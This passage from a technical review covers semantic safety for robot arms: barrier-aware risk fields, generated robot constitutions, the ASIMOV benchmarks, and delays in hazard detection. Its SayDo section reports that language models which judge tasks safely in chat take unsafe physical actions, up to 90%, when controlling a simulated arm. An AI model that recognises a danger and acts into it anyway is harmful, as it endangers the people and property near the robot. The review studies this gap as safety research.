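Brunke and colleagues developed a semantic safety filter for robot arms in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025). As Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026) describe it in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, the filter uses a language model to identify unsafe conditions in a three-dimensional map of labelled objects. Such a filter could stop an arm from holding a cup of water over a laptop, even though the two never touch. It relies on a fixed set of relations, such as "on", "near" and "around", and doesn't account for whether something between the objects would block the harm.

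Lee and colleagues address this with a risk field that takes account of barriers. If a shelf stands between the cup and the laptop, spilled water will probably land on the shelf. For each pair of objects, a language model supplies six weights, one for each direction, because holding a hammer above a glass is more dangerous than holding it beside the glass. It also estimates how quickly the risk fades with distance. The risk from one object is

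$$V = f(A\,w)\; e^{-d_{\text{free}}^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad A = \frac{d_{\text{line}}}{d_{\text{free}}}.$$

The weight $w$ blends the six directions, and $\sigma$ sets how far the risk spreads, typically 3 to 20 centimetres. The distance $d_{\text{line}}$ runs straight through any barrier, while $d_{\text{free}}$ is the shortest path around it. If nothing is in the way, $A = 1$. The function $f(u) = 50u + (10^6 - 50)u^{200}$ makes the cost extremely high for weights very close to 1, so a planner treats them almost as prohibitions.

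In one test, a point above a laptop was 23 centimetres from it in a straight line. Placing a table between the two lengthened the path through free space to 39.5 centimetres and reduced the penalty at that point from about 308,000 to 0.9. Under this field, the robot can therefore carry water over a covered laptop.

However, the cost is probably too sensitive to small barriers. Because of the exponent of 200, a barrier that lengthens the path by 5% reduces $f$ by a factor of about 9,500 for a weight very close to 1. A cup just behind the edge of a shelf could then count as almost harmless, although a splash could easily reach the laptop.

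Lee and colleagues tested route planning in three simulated kitchen scenes. They judged the routes using separate risk maps made by people, on which 0 means harmless and values near 1 mean very dangerous.

| Task | Average risk, avoiding collisions only | Average risk with the field | Change in path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass past fragile objects | 0.654 | 0.014 | 0.96 to 1.86 m |
| Cup of water past a laptop | 0.580 | 0.408 | 0.68 to 0.91 m |
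| Banana past a hot stove | 0.275 | 0.014 | 1.45 to 1.75 m |

The field reduced the risk in every scene, but only modestly for the laptop, where the riskiest point on the route still scored 0.69. The planner weighs risk against other factors such as path length, so the field makes dangerous positions less likely but doesn't rule them out. The simulator also supplied the objects' identities and positions, which a real robot would have to infer from its cameras.

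Like Chen and colleagues' ratings, the weights depend on the pair of objects and not on the task, so a robot that keeps liquid away from a hot pan would struggle to make soup. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) aims to make risk fields depend on the task as well as the objects.

### Written constitutions for robots

Instead of creating a map, a model can check each instruction against written rules. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call such a list of rules a constitution and generate it automatically:

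1. Take an ordinary photograph of a home or office, and have an image model add something dangerous, such as a chainsaw on the table.
2. Have a vision-language model invent several contexts for the new picture, with good and bad instructions for each. Grasping the chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table.
3. Have the model write rules that would prevent the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
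4. Combine the rules, leaving out any that repeat or conflict with earlier ones.

The language model also refines the rules by generating a case in which following a rule would be wrong, amending the rule, and repeating until it finds no more cases. For example, a rule against injuring people would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, so the amended rule requires the robot to minimise harm. Amendments raised one constitution's agreement with human judgements from 68.7% to 80.6%. They also made the rules more general and wordier, which may make them harder for an owner to check.

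Sermanet and colleagues measured agreement on ASIMOV, a benchmark they built from altered photographs, hospital injury reports and ethical dilemmas. Most questions ask whether an instruction is undesirable in a given context. Agreement reached 84.3% with a generated constitution, higher than with human-written constitutions or none at all. The benchmark tests judgements about instructions, not how well a robot carries them out, so a robot that correctly approves "bring the soup" could still spill it.

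### How well models judge physical danger

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to video and to the limits of particular robots. The best models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury from a written description 92% of the time, but the top score was only 74% when they had to judge how an action would change the danger. Two of the three leading models scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower on video than on text.

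In another test, the models received a picture and a limit, such as the maximum weight the robot could lift, and had to point to suitable objects. They broke the limit in 39–75% of cases. These failures may matter more for a home robot than the high scores on text, because the robot has to apply its knowledge to what its camera shows and act with a particular gripper.

Timing was also difficult. In videos of accidents about to happen, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by an average of 0.75 seconds. The water-carrying arm that Tsai and colleagues described took about that long to stop, so an estimate that late could use up all the time the arm needed.

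The latest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out in July 2026 and tests models that direct a robot's other software. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, the model must refuse tasks that break the robot's limits, stop the robot when a person comes too close, block tasks that the robot probably can't do, and ask for help when an instruction is unclear. Google introduced the benchmark alongside Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for high-level planning. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that this model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Its estimates of when key events happen in video, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, were off by an average of 0.96 seconds.

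*ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) tested 22 language models on robot safety. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of risky answers, at 9%. Most models did better on hazards from equipment and surroundings than on norms for working with people. This is a concern for robots in homes, where such norms vary a lot.

A model may also recognise a danger and act dangerously anyway. In *SayDo* (2026), six models faced eleven hazardous tasks, first as questions about an imagined robot and then while controlling a simulated arm. The average rate of unsafe actions rose from 14% to 47%. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, accounted for the whole increase:

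| Model | Unsafe choices in chat | Unsafe actions with the arm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2% | 80% |
| Kimi K3 | 12% | 80% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 42% | 90% |

Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% in every setting, and the GPT models stayed at or below 10%. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) tested seven closed models and reached a less reassuring conclusion, that their refusals don't carry over to robot control. The tasks may explain some of the difference. One was to put a "black brick" into a pot of water, but the brick was a lithium power bank, so the model had to recognise the hazard from the picture.

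These results support CORE's approach of having the model only identify hazards while a separate filter controls the motion. The model then can't identify a hazard and still drive the robot into it. But CORE also used an open-weight model, and its filter can't enforce a rule that the model leaves out.

### When a plausible rule is wrong for this home

A robot can use general knowledge to infer what is dangerous in most homes, but a particular home may be different. A rule to keep drinks away from laptops may be too strict for an owner who wants their coffee next to the keyboard. Missing a hazard is more dangerous. A model may classify serving peanut biscuits as safe because the picture doesn't show that a guest has an allergy. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly objects that ASIMOV-Agentic doesn't establish what a particular robot is allowed to do at a particular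 site.

One reply is that people can correct the rules. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review every constitution and adapt it to the place where the robot works. A factory might add a rule that robots must freeze when people are around, whereas a hospital may need them to keep working near people. Owners would probably find it easier to correct a list than to write one, because the list includes dangers they would have forgotten. However, one generated constitution has 306 lines, and few owners would read that carefully.

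Demonstrations could also correct the rules, as in Chen and colleagues' method. If the owner repeatedly places a cup close to the laptop, the first factor in the viability formula rises. But this factor can't exceed 1, so the viability can't exceed the adjusted prior. If the model rates the cup and laptop as having no chance of being safe together, the adjusted prior reaches the threshold of 0.1 only when they are 21 centimetres apart. The robot would then never place the cup closer than that, however many demonstrations it received, unless someone changed the rating.

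This limit is useful when the demonstrator is careless but a nuisance when the model is wrong. A reasonable compromise would let owners relax rules that protect only their own property, such as the laptop, but not rules that protect other people.

The robot could also ask for help when it is uncertain. ASIMOV-Agentic rewards models for doing this, which should prevent some mistakes. But a model that is confident the peanut biscuits are harmless won't ask about them, so a robot that serves food would need a standing instruction to ask about allergies, whatever it sees.

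### When the rule arrives too late

In some of CORE's failures, the model produced the right rule, but only after the robot had gone somewhere unsafe. CORE takes about 5 seconds to turn an image into an updated map, and at 0.35 metres per second the robot covers 1.8 metres in that time. An arm moving at 0.5 metres per second would cover 2.6 metres, which is further than most tabletop arms can reach.

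In CORE's tests, a smaller version of the model, with less than half as many parameters, took 2.2 seconds instead of 4.1, but its accuracy on unsafe regions fell from 85% to 67%. Over a 4-metre approach, the smaller model could process five images and the larger one two. If errors were independent from image to image, the smaller model would miss the hazard in every image 0.4% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the larger one. If each model instead repeated the same mistake in every image, the rates would be 33% and 15%. The better choice therefore depends on how often the errors repeat, which CORE did not measure.

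Preparing rules in advance seems more promising for manipulation. Lee and colleagues' system took 2.1 seconds to get weights for a new pair of objects from a language model, but less than a hundredth of a millisecond to look up stored ones. It could then update a risk field for 20 objects in 57 milliseconds. A robot in a kitchen could prepare the rules for everything it sees before picking up a knife.

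This doesn't help when a toddler runs in while the arm is moving. The robot then needs a fast, fixed rule that stops or slows it near any person, and that rule shouldn't depend solely on a vision-language model. In *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, Google DeepMind describes such a stop in the earlier Gemini Robotics 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card for the newer version, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which would rule out carrying hot soup past a child.
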